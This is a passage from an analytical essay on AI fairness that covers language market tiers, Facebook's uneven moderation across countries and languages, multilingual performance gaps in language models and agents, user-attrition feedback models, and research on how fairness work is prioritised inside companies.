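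System cards from 2026 suggest that Anthropic, at least, has added political tests to its demographic tests rather than replacing them. A June card gives about two pages each to political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, a set of questions from 2022 that measures demographic bias. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again includes bias and integrity among the standard tests. However, Anthropic built a new political test with 1,350 pairs of prompts in 2025, while it still uses BBQ to measure demographic bias. Keeping an old test takes little work, and BBQ may detect less as models learn to answer "not enough information".

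Page counts can't show whether political tests displaced demographic ones, because they don't measure how much work went into each test. Suppose a team spent 800 hours on demographic tests and none on political tests for one model, then spent 400 hours on political tests for the next. If it still spent 800 hours on demographic tests, the political work was an addition, even though the demographic share of the total fell from 100% to 67%. If demographic work fell to 500 hours, the political work displaced it only if the team moved the other 300 hours to political tests. The team might have cut those hours anyway.

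Showing that political testing displaced demographic testing would require records from the same company before and after it began political testing. The records would need to cover staff time, the number of groups and harms tested, and whether a bad demographic result could still delay a launch. They would also need to distinguish tests the company stopped running from tests it stopped publishing. Comparing companies that sell to the US government with similar ones that don't would help isolate the effect of the government's demands. The case for displacement would be strong if demographic testing fell only among the sellers, and fell after the order. An equal drop in both groups would more likely be due to buyers' general indifference.

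No developer has published such records. The public evidence shows that political tests are growing more elaborate while demographic tests continue in an older form, and that some companies report less about stereotypes than they once did. An agency could improve that evidence without any new rule, because the budget office's memo already lets it ask a vendor for the results of bias tests and does not limit such requests to political bias.

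## Large language markets first, and how a gap can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic based their political tests on American politics, and OpenAI started its tests in English. Companies often launch language products in a similar way, sorting countries or languages into market tiers by business opportunity and working down from the top tier. A manager on a text prediction team told Madaio and colleagues that its language features usually started with English in the United States and Canada, then moved through "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3" languages.

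### Why the largest languages come first

Much of the cost of supporting a language doesn't depend on how many people speak it. An internal Facebook document from 2019 estimated that training software properly to detect hate speech in one market takes 4,000 manual reviews a day, according to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. That is about 1.5 million reviews a year, or one for every 68 users in a market of 100 million and about three for every two users in a market of one million. The lower cost per user gives the company a reason to favor the large market even before it considers how much advertisers will pay to reach each user.

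Testing tends to follow the order of launches, because a team has users, complaints and data only in places where it has launched. Launching in tiers could help with fairness by letting a team test its product in one place and learn from the results before moving on to the next, but participants in the study said that launches did not appear to depend on disaggregated evaluations. A technical manager said his company sometimes had a clear signal to enter a new language and sometimes simply saw an opportunity.

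### A tool that arrives two years late

The text prediction manager also saw an ethical problem with tiers. The product was supposed to make people more productive, and people in the top markets were already ahead. If a Tier 3 language got a feature two years later, the manager argued, the "opportunity gap will keep widening and widening". Madaio and colleagues accept this argument if the tool does raise productivity and if higher productivity is good.

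The argument also depends on what happens after the two years. Suppose a worker in the top tier produces 100 units a year, one in the bottom tier produces 50, and the tool adds 10%. While only the top tier has the tool, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.2. When the bottom tier gets it, the ratio returns to 2, although the bottom-tier worker has missed two years of gains, or 10 units in total.

If the company improves the tool by 10% every year, and each version reaches the bottom tier two years late, the ratio rises to 2.42 and stays there. A constant delay therefore widens the relative gap only once. The gap would keep widening only if the delay lengthened or early users turned their head start into further advantages, such as contracts that pay for better equipment. That could easily happen, but the study didn't measure productivity in any tier, so the manager's claim remains an argument about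 what is likely.

### Facebook's spending by country

The best-documented case of unequal spending across languages comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. News organisations obtained redacted copies. *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, published in News India Times, describes a 2020 summary showing that 84% of the "global remit/language coverage" in the company's budget against misinformation went to the United States, which had less than 10% of its daily users. The other 16% went to the rest of the world, so Facebook budgeted at least 47 times as much per daily user in the United States as elsewhere. TIME reported a similar split, 87% to 13%, for the time spent classifying misinformation.

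These figures cover only one kind of moderation work in an American election year, and English-language software built for Americans presumably helped users in other countries too. But user numbers can't explain the split, because India was Facebook's largest market, with 410 million users.

Facebook also explicitly ranked countries, sorting them into four tiers at the end of 2019 for the coming elections, as Platformer's *The tier list* reported. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero, where staff monitored the network continuously from "war rooms". Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy got most of the same help, and 22 other countries had no war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would review election material only if moderators escalated it to the company.

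The ranking was only partly commercial. Facebook said it decided where to use AI based on market size and the risks in each country, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the approach followed United Nations guidance that companies should consider the scale and severity of harm. Her argument is reasonable, since no company can watch every country equally closely, and India's place in tier zero shows that a poorer country could rank at the top.

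### Missing software and wrongful removals

However, a high rank didn't guarantee working software. According to an internal document, which a source dated to 2021, much anti-Muslim content in India went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, the programs that detect prohibited posts. Facebook replied that its software had been able to detect hate speech in Hindi since 2018 and in Bengali since 2020, and that it had added detection of violence and incitement for both languages in 2021. Both accounts could be true if the early classifiers missed most of the hate speech, but that is a guess.

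Facebook regarded Ethiopia as at high risk of violence. In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two biggest languages, and a civil war began there later that year. By October 2021 the company said it could detect hate speech in both.

Users also had difficulty reporting abuse themselves, because Facebook had only partly translated its reporting forms into Pashto and Dari, Afghanistan's main languages. Facebook offered its menus in more than 110 languages, but Reuters found that its rules were unavailable in about half of them. If these gaps persist, they matter more now, because Meta has relied on users to report most hateful posts since January 2025.

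Facebook also removed too much content in Arabic, its third most common language. According to a December 2020 document reported by WIRED, its software for detecting terrorist content in Arabic was wrong 77% of the time. Facebook disputed the figure and said it had seen no evidence of such poor performance. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes, according to Facebook's own documents. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate for all Arabic removals was probably lower.

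Arabic is hard to moderate because speakers of some dialects can't understand each other. Most of the reviewers worked in Morocco, and according to one document, mistakes on posts from outside North Africa were "virtually guaranteed". The company also barely had enough labelled posts to maintain one Arabic classifier, and a lead engineer thought separate classifiers for each dialect were impossible. That shortage partly reflects earlier hiring decisions, since people have to label the posts the software learns from.

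Facebook had a commercial reason to fix this. According to the December 2020 document, wrongful penalties on accounts were holding back growth and video views in the region.

One of Facebook's data scientists estimated that the company removed less than 5% of hate speech worldwide. In Afghanistan, it took action on an estimated 0.23%, according to an internal study quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. Facebook (2021) responded that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters. That figure is a worldwide average, so it could hide a rise in Pashto hate speech.

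Spending also followed criticism. After United Nations investigators connected Facebook to the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, the company put a lot of money and staff into the country. It expanded its list of slurs in the local language and caught thousands more of them. A former employee said there was less incentive to work on lower-profile countries, so Facebook did not use many of these measures elsewhere. Hate speech persists even in Myanmar, where Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 seriously hateful posts in a year on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok.

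The text prediction manager worried about people who would wait years for a useful product, whereas Facebook's users in Ethiopia and Afghanistan already had the product but were still waiting for the protection that should have come with it. A later launch would have denied them a way to communicate, but might have spared them some of the harm.

### How well current models work across languages

Language models need far less work per language than Facebook's classifiers did, because a single model learns many languages at once. Their performance still depends on how much text is available. Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text or labelled data exists for it, however many people speak it. Some studies classify Hindi and Bengali, the fourth and seventh most spoken languages in the world, as low-resource.

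The gap has nearly closed for the best models on exam-style questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares its models' scores in 14 languages with their English scores on the same general knowledge test. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% of its English score in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, a West African language. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6% in Hindi but only 87.0% in Yoruba. People who choose a smaller model to save money or time face a larger gap.

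Results are worse when a model has to carry out a task instead of choosing an answer. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on six websites built for the study, including a shop, a railway booking system and a government portal. Each site had identical versions in five languages, and the agents were given the same tasks in each. In one example, an agent working in English set the price filter before choosing a product, but in Bengali it skipped the filter and picked something too expensive. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

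| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.6 Luna, but its gap with English is larger in three of the four languages. In Urdu, the gap grew from 9.3 points to 15.6. Language gaps are rarely measured in two successive products, and this comparison shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily have smaller ones. But it is one test of two models, and it doesn't show why the gap grew. Gemini's results suggest that large gaps aren't inevitable, at least in these languages.

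Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BabelArena*, tested five larger models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. All five scored 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in low-resource languages such as Khmer, Lao and Tamil than in high-resource ones such as English and French. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed 51.3% of tasks in the high-resource languages and 44.8% in the low-resource ones. Some of the difference may come from the test itself, because the translations into low-resource languages received slightly lower quality ratings.

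Kuang and colleagues also measured a gap in cost. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. On one set of tasks, the models processed 1.69 to 2.06 times as many tokens in low-resource languages as in English, although the conversations had about the same number of turns. Suppose an attempt costs $1 in English and succeeds half the time, while an attempt in Lao costs $2 and succeeds 44% of the time. Each completed task then costs $2 in English and about $4.50 in Lao. Comparing only the success rates would make the difference in service look much smaller.

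Open models, which anyone can download, seem to have larger gaps. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best open model tested scored above 88 for translation quality in high-resource languages but below 50 in low-resource ones, a score the paper treats as unusable. *Left Behind* (2026) found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The one model designed specifically to cover many languages did worst, because it answered in a related but wrong language.

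None of these studies shows that market tiers caused the gaps. Rich countries have produced more digital text, so even a company that ignored revenue would find it easier to train models in their languages.

### Which languages developers test

Developers' published tests cover much less than their products do. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual tests for 35% of the releases, and reported safety tests in several languages for only four: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya.

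Suitable ready-made tests don't exist for every language. Uppadhyay and colleagues also reviewed 51 collections of tests covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 kinds of task, such as reasoning, coding and safety. About 160 low-resource languages usually had tests for only one to three, most often translation or sorting text by sentiment or topic. Almost no safety tests exist for these languages. A developer could therefore run every available test in one of them without finding out whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

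In 56% of the cases where a dataset covered a language, the questions were also translated from English. Translation makes scores comparable across languages, but a Yoruba speaker may want help with a local land dispute rather than with American law. African and Indian researchers have written tests in their own languages, but the developers in the audit hardly used them.

A model that saw the English answers in training can also score misleadingly well on a translated test. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven recent models. They found them in 67.9% of model-language combinations on an older paraphrase test, but in only 1.7% on the general knowledge test that Anthropic uses. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain high scores on that test, although their method works less well in low-resource languages.

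### A model of users who leave

A gap in service can grow without any further decision by the company if the people it serves badly stop using the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple model. For each group:

next period's users = current users × retention rate + new arrivals

A group's retention rate is the share of its users who stay, and it falls as the group's error rate rises. After each period, the company retrains the system to minimize the average error over its current users.

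Suppose that group A has 9,000 users, keeps 90% of them each period and gains 900 new ones. It loses 900 and gains 900, so it stays at 9,000. Group B has 1,000 users, gets worse service, keeps 80% and gains 100. In the first period it loses 200 people and gains 100. It goes on shrinking until losses equal arrivals, which happens when

users = new arrivals ÷ (1 − retention rate)

For B, that is 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500.

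| Period | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| After 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 9.1% |
| After 5 | 9,000 | 664 | 6.9% |
| After 10 | 9,000 | 554 | 5.8% |
| Long run | 9,000 | 500 | 5.3% |
| Long run if B's retention falls to 75% | 9,000 | 400 | 4.3% |

So far B has lost half its members, but the service its remaining members get is no worse than before. The gap in service grows only when B's smaller share affects the retrained system. At first, A's error rate counts nine times as much as B's in the average, and once B has 500 members, it counts 18 times as much. If improving the system for one group makes it worse for the other, the training will increasingly favour A. If the worse service lowers B's retention to 75%, the group settles at 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400 members, and its influence on the average falls again.

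Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. In their simplest example, the system must choose a single number for everyone. The ideal number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and a user's error is the square of the distance from their ideal. When the groups are the same size, the system chooses 0, which is fair because everyone has an error of 1. This compromise doesn't last if chance makes the second group slightly larger, because the system's choice moves towards +1, the first group's error rises and more of its members leave. With the retention rule in the example, a small imbalance grows by about 10% each round (a factor of 3/e).

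They also simulated a system that sorted points from two equally large groups into two classes. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first, but after about 300 rounds of retraining, it had fallen sharply for one group in most runs.

### What people said and what the researchers simulated

The researchers then tested part of the model on people. They built autocomplete programs from 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or standard American English, with help from one of the programs. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

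The researchers used these answers to estimate retention for different mixes of training data. They put the estimates into the model to calculate how the two groups would grow or shrink. They did not observe whether real users left over several periods, because they considered such an experiment too expensive. The workers also typed the dialect they were assigned, whether or not they spoke it, and people who say they would stop using a free program may not do so.

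The paper proposes a remedy that doesn't require demographic details, which many product teams can't collect. The training gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, whoever they belong to, instead of minimising the average error. In the autocomplete study, this raised median satisfaction with autocomplete for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and estimated retention from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for users of standard English.

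The remedy can fail if large errors come from spam or sabotage instead of a neglected group, because it then prioritizes reducing errors for the spammers. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using it for decisions about loans, admissions or crime, because the people with the largest errors may not be the people society has treated unfairly.

### Three routes to a wider gap

The manager's argument and Hashimoto's model involve different kinds of compounding. In the manager's argument, the benefits arrive late. Companies' staff have described the delays, and Facebook has given dates for some of its classifiers, but the effect on people's income or opportunities is an inference.

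A gap can also grow if people leave a service that works badly for them, because the data then shrink and the service gets worse. Researchers have measured differences in error between groups and in people's stated willingness to stay, but they have seen the full cycle only in simulations. GPT-6 Luna's wider gap in Urdu isn't evidence for the cycle, since nothing suggests that Urdu speakers had left. Training data can be scarce even when no one has left, as with the Arabic dialects for which Facebook had too few reviewers.

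The remaining way a gap can grow is for future decisions to be based on a measure that reflects past disadvantage, as happened when the health risk score counted lower past spending on Black patients as lower need. The measurements are strongest for this route because they come from real patients' records. Market tiers could have a similar effect if a company estimates the opportunity in a language from its current revenue there. A bad product would earn little, and the low revenue would seem to justify spending little on that language. The accounts of market tiers don't say how companies make these estimates, so this is only a possibility.

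### Why a gap may not grow

People who get a product later sometimes get a better one. Early users put up with the faults and pay higher prices, and their complaints help the company fix the product before others get it. A Yoruba speaker who starts using AI today can choose a model that answers general knowledge questions nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, without having used the weaker models that came before it. This weakens the manager's argument most for products that improve quickly, and least where early users gained something lasting, such as customers or qualifications.

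General models can also improve in languages that their developers never test. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), government AI safety institutes tested two models in nine languages other than English. One of the models could work in other languages even though its developer officially listed only English. A model may therefore serve users well in a language with no published tests, but they have to find that out for themselves. The Kazakh and Mongolian results show that even a model built for many languages can perform poorly in some of them.

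Today's language models also learn mostly from large collections of text, so a language's share of users affects its share of the training data less directly than in Hashimoto's model. A shortage of training data can be easy to correct, too. Monjur and colleagues substantially improved open models in the four low-resource languages with a small amount of extra training on tasks from their own test. People who leave a bad product may find a better one elsewhere and be no worse off.

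The model fails for people who can't leave. Facebook worked with phone companies in countries such as Myanmar and Ghana to offer free access to its app and a few other services, and for millions of people this became the main way to use the internet. If group B's members had no alternative, the company might keep 95% of them however many errors it made. With 100 new arrivals each period, the group would then grow from 1,000 to 2,000, and a manager who looked only at user numbers would see a success. The company would have plenty of data to improve the service but less commercial reason to do so. Similarly, hospital patients scored by software and bank clients whose transfers are held up by a fraud detector didn't choose those systems, so the number of users doesn't show how well the systems treat them.

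## Whether good intentions survive inside companies

When people can't leave a system that treats them badly, the company's own staff often have to push for a fix. Many of them want to help, and in a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, people who build AI tended to rank fairness above performance, while the general public cared more about safety and privacy. But employees' values may have little effect on what their employer funds.

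The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies examine practitioners who do responsible AI work, the industry's name for work inside companies on fairness, transparency, privacy and related aims. More than 120 report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. But studies published since 2023 also describe dedicated jobs and established procedures for fairness testing, which earlier studies rarely found.

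### More fairness staff, same priorities

Many of the complaints come from recent studies, so the two findings can't be reconciled by treating the complaints as old and the progress as new. Of the 161 studies, 54 appeared before 2023 and 107 since. Even if all 54 earlier studies reported that fairness had low priority, at least 67 of the later ones (63%) must have reported it too. Some of the later studies use interviews from several years before publication, so they describe recent conditions only roughly. The count also doesn't measure how many companies neglect fairness, because it includes any study whose participants describe the problem at all.

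Both findings can be true because fairness work can grow and still be a small part of what a company does. Suppose a company goes from two fairness specialists and 1,000 other AI developers to ten specialists and 5,000 developers. Researchers who visit will find a team with job titles and procedures instead of two enthusiasts, but each specialist will still have to keep up with 500 developers.

The progress seems real. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and some tests began with an informal conversation. One company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. In later studies, some developers call fairness testing a habit, and teams look for bias in their training data before they build anything. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had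 come to take AI ethics more seriously. Few studies have followed the same people over time, which gives better evidence of change than comparing separate groups of volunteers.

Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large companies to test for bias, because a firm that may run out of money next year has little time for it. Even in large companies, practitioners describe understaffed teams and insecure jobs. Companies usually assign engineers and data scientists to model development first, which leaves few people with the technical skills to run the tests.

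### The cost of speaking up

The usual baseline for this research is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), for which Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Teams often looked for gaps between races or genders only after someone outside the company had complained. Academic research mostly offered ways to correct a model, but practitioners wanted help collecting better data and testing when they knew little about their users' demographics. In a comparable 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important. The two surveys recruited people differently, so some of the increase may come from who answered.

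Madaio and three colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges* (2020). They found that fairness work often depended on individual advocates who took it on themselves. Reporting a problem just before a launch may delay everyone else's work, and participants worried that this would hurt their standing and careers. A colleague who notices the same problem and says nothing avoids this risk unless the failure later becomes public.

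A checklist that every team must complete before a launch can make fairness concerns easier to raise, because nobody has to volunteer to be difficult. In a 2024 follow-up, Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers adapting checklist items to their own work, which few teams had done a few years earlier. But practitioners in several studies fear that teams will just tick the boxes when nobody has time to investigate the answers.

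Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues had moved to better-funded work because fairness projects lacked time and support. Others stayed but took on tasks outside their jobs to keep the work going, and some burned out. If enough committed people leave, a company can lose its advocates for fairness without telling anyone to stop working on it.

### Two hours a week

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fairness Practices in Industry* that a company can have a fairness team and still give fairness little time. In 2022 they interviewed 11 machine learning engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts a person sees. All seven companies had a fairness team, and every participant was personally interested in bias and had to look for it as part of the job.

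Nine of the 11 nevertheless spent only about 5% of their working time on it, and the other two spent up to 10%. At 5%, or two hours of a 40-hour week, one engineer would need about a year and a half to finish a month's worth of full-time work.

Most participants said they could choose whether to act on the fairness team's feedback, but they had to follow the legal team's decisions about what data they could use. One participant said of the lawyers, "If they said no, then it is a clear No". Engineers were on call to repair a model that stopped working, but they didn't treat an unfair model as that kind of emergency.

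The fairness team's lack of authority was only one reason engineers set its feedback aside. The legal team gave clear rules early on, while the fairness team's comments often came after engineers had built the model and sometimes referred to an older version. Engineers didn't always understand the terms, and they thought some problems couldn't be solved in the kind of model they used. A fairness team with the power to block a launch would still need to tell engineers exactly what to change.

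Not all the engineers wanted more time. Seven said it would help but were neutral about spending it, and only two thought they should spend much more. One felt that a platform they had worked on did too little harm to justify the effort. Another would have liked more time but accepted that other metrics mattered more to the organisation. These engineers had come to judge the work by their employer's priorities, though they had not exactly given up their good intentions. Some of them may also have been right about their own product, since the study did not measure how much harm any of the systems did.

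Smaller teams may have no fairness specialists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* reports on 26 practitioners who were all asked the same 15 open-ended questions. Their projects took place in 23 countries, mostly in teams of four to 12 people. Participants needed practical experience with AI but not with fairness work, and some at first confused fairness with accuracy. They often ranked fairness below the model's performance, delivery deadlines and missing features. Several worked in research instead of commercial development, so these pressures didn't always come from a company, but the result suggests that fairness gets lower priority in ordinary projects as well as in large corporations.

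### Fairness within a performance limit

Fairness specialists have to negotiate with colleagues whose main job is something else. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts about evaluating fairness under business constraints. The constraints they describe are competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win managers' support. The experts looked for a result that was good enough, and the researchers call this process of working within constraints towards an acceptable compromise "pragmatic fairness".

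*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), the dissertation that gives the full account of the study, contains many examples. One team wanted to audit a model, but the model's owners said they had no time and told the team to come back in three to six months. One expert said colleagues might sincerely believe in fairness but would still do the work that got them promoted. Another thought that asking users about unfairness in an unreleased product would be too great a publicity risk, even if the users signed confidentiality agreements.

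Several of the experts worked around these obstacles. One team created test accounts for invented people, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to them. This requires few resources and no personal data, but it reflects only what the team imagines such a nurse would do. Other experts had no data on race or gender, so they measured how unequally a platform spread attention among all its users. This can show that a few musicians get most of the listeners, but not whether the neglected musicians have anything else in common.

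When deciding how much unfairness to accept, three of the experts made the model as fair as they could without letting a business measure, such as how much people used the product, fall by more than a fixed amount.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ranking system has a 10-point gap between two groups of creators and that the company will accept a 0.5% loss of user engagement. The fairness team has three possible repairs, whose effects add up:

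| Repair | Reduction in the gap | Loss of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 0.1% |
| B | 2 points | 0.3% |
| C | 8 points | 0.7% |

The team can make repairs A and B, which together lower engagement by 0.4% and leave a gap of seven points. It can't make repair C, although C narrows the gap most per unit of engagement lost. If the company had instead capped the gap at four points and asked for the smallest loss of engagement, the same team with the same tools would have chosen C alone and left a gap of two points.

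Smith suggests that setting a limit on unfairness might be ideal but is often unrealistic, because business objectives usually come first. Setting a limit on lost performance at least lets a fairness team reduce engagement by some amount without having to argue for every change. It also protects the platform's audience, whose experience may get worse when the system gives more attention to neglected creators.

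The business also influenced which groups the experts compared. One expert said academics usually think of race and gender, while a music company might compare large producers with small ones, or popular genres with less popular ones. Smith notes that these comparisons may overlap with older inequalities, for instance if poorer musicians have worse recording equipment. A team can't know the extent of that overlap if it never looks at race or income.

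The experts probably weren't typical. Eleven worked in industry and ten in universities, and Smith recruited them first through people she knew and then through their contacts. Some may also have given answers that made them look good, which makes their unflattering admissions about missing data, weak measures and commercial limits more believable.

### Four arguments for a budget

Deng and colleagues find that practitioners try to win support for responsible AI work by reducing the effort it takes, arguing that it will bring long-term benefits, showing that customers want it, or pointing to regulation.

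Software tools and checklists reduce the effort of assessing fairness. A tool that computes error rates by group can save a team weeks of programming, but the team still needs to know how to use it well. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which doesn't stop the model from using other information that reveals their sex. In another, many practitioners ran all the fairness measures a tool offered without understanding them, and used the results to justify their model.

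The business case for fairness work rests on reputation, customer loyalty and lower legal risk. One of Smith's experts called poor service for a group of users a "market vulnerability", since a competitor might win them over. Another said that fairness work depends on the company making enough money to survive. These arguments are reasonable, and a practitioner who refused to use them might get no budget.

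But a business case protects only the harms that cost the company money. The dictation app in the earlier example misheard 1,000,000 users with a regional accent slightly and 20,000 users with a speech impairment badly. Suppose each user brings in $5 a year, and a repair would keep an extra 2% of the first group and an extra 20% of the second. The yearly benefit is

users × extra share who stay × revenue per user

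This gives $100,000 for the accent and $20,000 for the impairment. If each repair costs $50,000 a year, the company will make only the first, although the second would make ten times as much difference to each person's decision to stay. For someone who isn't a customer, such as a job applicant the software rejects, the revenue in the formula is zero.

Hadley and colleagues describe companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit their business incentives, and other researchers found companies using fairness tools mainly for public relations. In two studies, customer demand won support for work on explaining AI decisions, but that support also depends on business incentives.

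Regulation can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise cost it nothing, and companies sometimes prepare for a law before it takes effect. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers. Some were randomly chosen to see information about one of four kinds of regulation: a proposed general law on algorithms, the work of the agency that regulates their industry, existing law such as civil rights law, or data privacy law.

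Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports that all four messages made managers attach more importance to safety, but the effect on their concern about racial and gender bias was less clear. The researchers suggest that managers find accidents easier to measure than discrimination. All four messages also reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to use AI.

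The managers then divided an imaginary AI budget. Three of the messages led them to give two to three percentage points more to developing a strategy, taking most of it from training employees and buying software. They also planned to hire more managers, but no more technical staff. A practitioner who warns of regulation may therefore get a new policy before getting a budget for tests. These were intentions in a survey, though, and a manager facing an actual fine might spend differently.

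Deng and colleagues worry about much the same outcome, which they call symbolic compliance. They cite Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. Employers responded to vague legal duties by setting up personnel procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct even when little had changed for employees. A company could similarly appoint a fairness committee and document its meetings without letting the committee delay a product.

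### What experiments add to interviews

Most of the evidence so far comes from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia, though the review gives inconsistent figures for how many included Americans. People who care about fairness are more likely to volunteer for such research, and researchers seldom hear from the managers who refused those people's requests. Companies also support some of the research. Google helped fund *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers' ethical decisions about generative AI.

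Interviews can show how people explain a failure, but not whether the outcome would have been different with better data, more money or a reminder. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying those conditions among about 400 people. About 80% were taking a university machine learning course, many of whom had already worked as software engineers, and the rest were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of information in a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

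The researchers divided the programmers at random into four groups:

- The first received training data that did not represent the population properly.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

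Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

Bad data caused most of the bias. The programmers with representative data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of that benefit came from how they behaved. They worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more when the data were good. A company that offers a bonus for fairness but doesn't let its engineers collect suitable data would therefore waste part of the bonus.

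The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance, not their bias. Suppose a group's true average score is 250, and three programs predict 210, 230 and 250 for it. The average prediction is 230, which is 20 points too low. If a reminder makes the programmers more careful and their programs now predict 225, 230 and 235, the predictions are more consistent but still 20 points too low on average. A manager who looked only at total error would see an improvement, even though the bias had not changed.

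Programmers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs did worse than those of people who received only the reminder. This supports practitioners' requests for training along with tools. It also shows that information alone may not help someone who is already busy.

In the same experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. But two men's programs tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better than averaging two men's. If two programs' errors each have a variance of 1, the variance of their average is 0.9 when the correlation between the errors is 0.8, and 0.7 when it is 0.4. On this evidence, diverse hiring helps because colleagues make different mistakes, and a company shouldn't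 expect one woman on a team to remove its bias.

None of these programmers had a product manager waiting for a launch, and most were completing a graded assignment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether good intentions survive pressure from an employer. It does show that they can fail without that pressure if the data are bad enough. Several of the ten product teams described privacy rules and missing budgets, which can cause the same failure even when nobody in the company opposes fairness.

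Another experiment tested the arguments that people put to managers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, ran two online studies, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants learned that an AI system for hiring or lending treated groups unequally, and recommended whether a company should use it. In both cases the existing human process was even more unequal, but only some participants saw the figures for it.

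In the first study, some participants read an article arguing that no one can completely remove bias from AI. Compared with people who read nothing, they recommended the system less strongly, by 0.28 standard deviations, and thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. The drop in recommendations is enough to move a typical manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. Another article, which argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

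This is a problem for practitioners who rely on the fear of scandal. That fear may persuade a manager to pay for a fairness test, or to drop the system and return to human decisions that are less fair and harder to check. If the manager drops the system, the company faces less risk of a lawsuit, but the people it judges may be worse off. Telling managers how the existing process performs made them rate the AI more favourably and worry less about lawsuits. But those who had read the pessimistic article seemed less interested in comparing the AI with the existing process.

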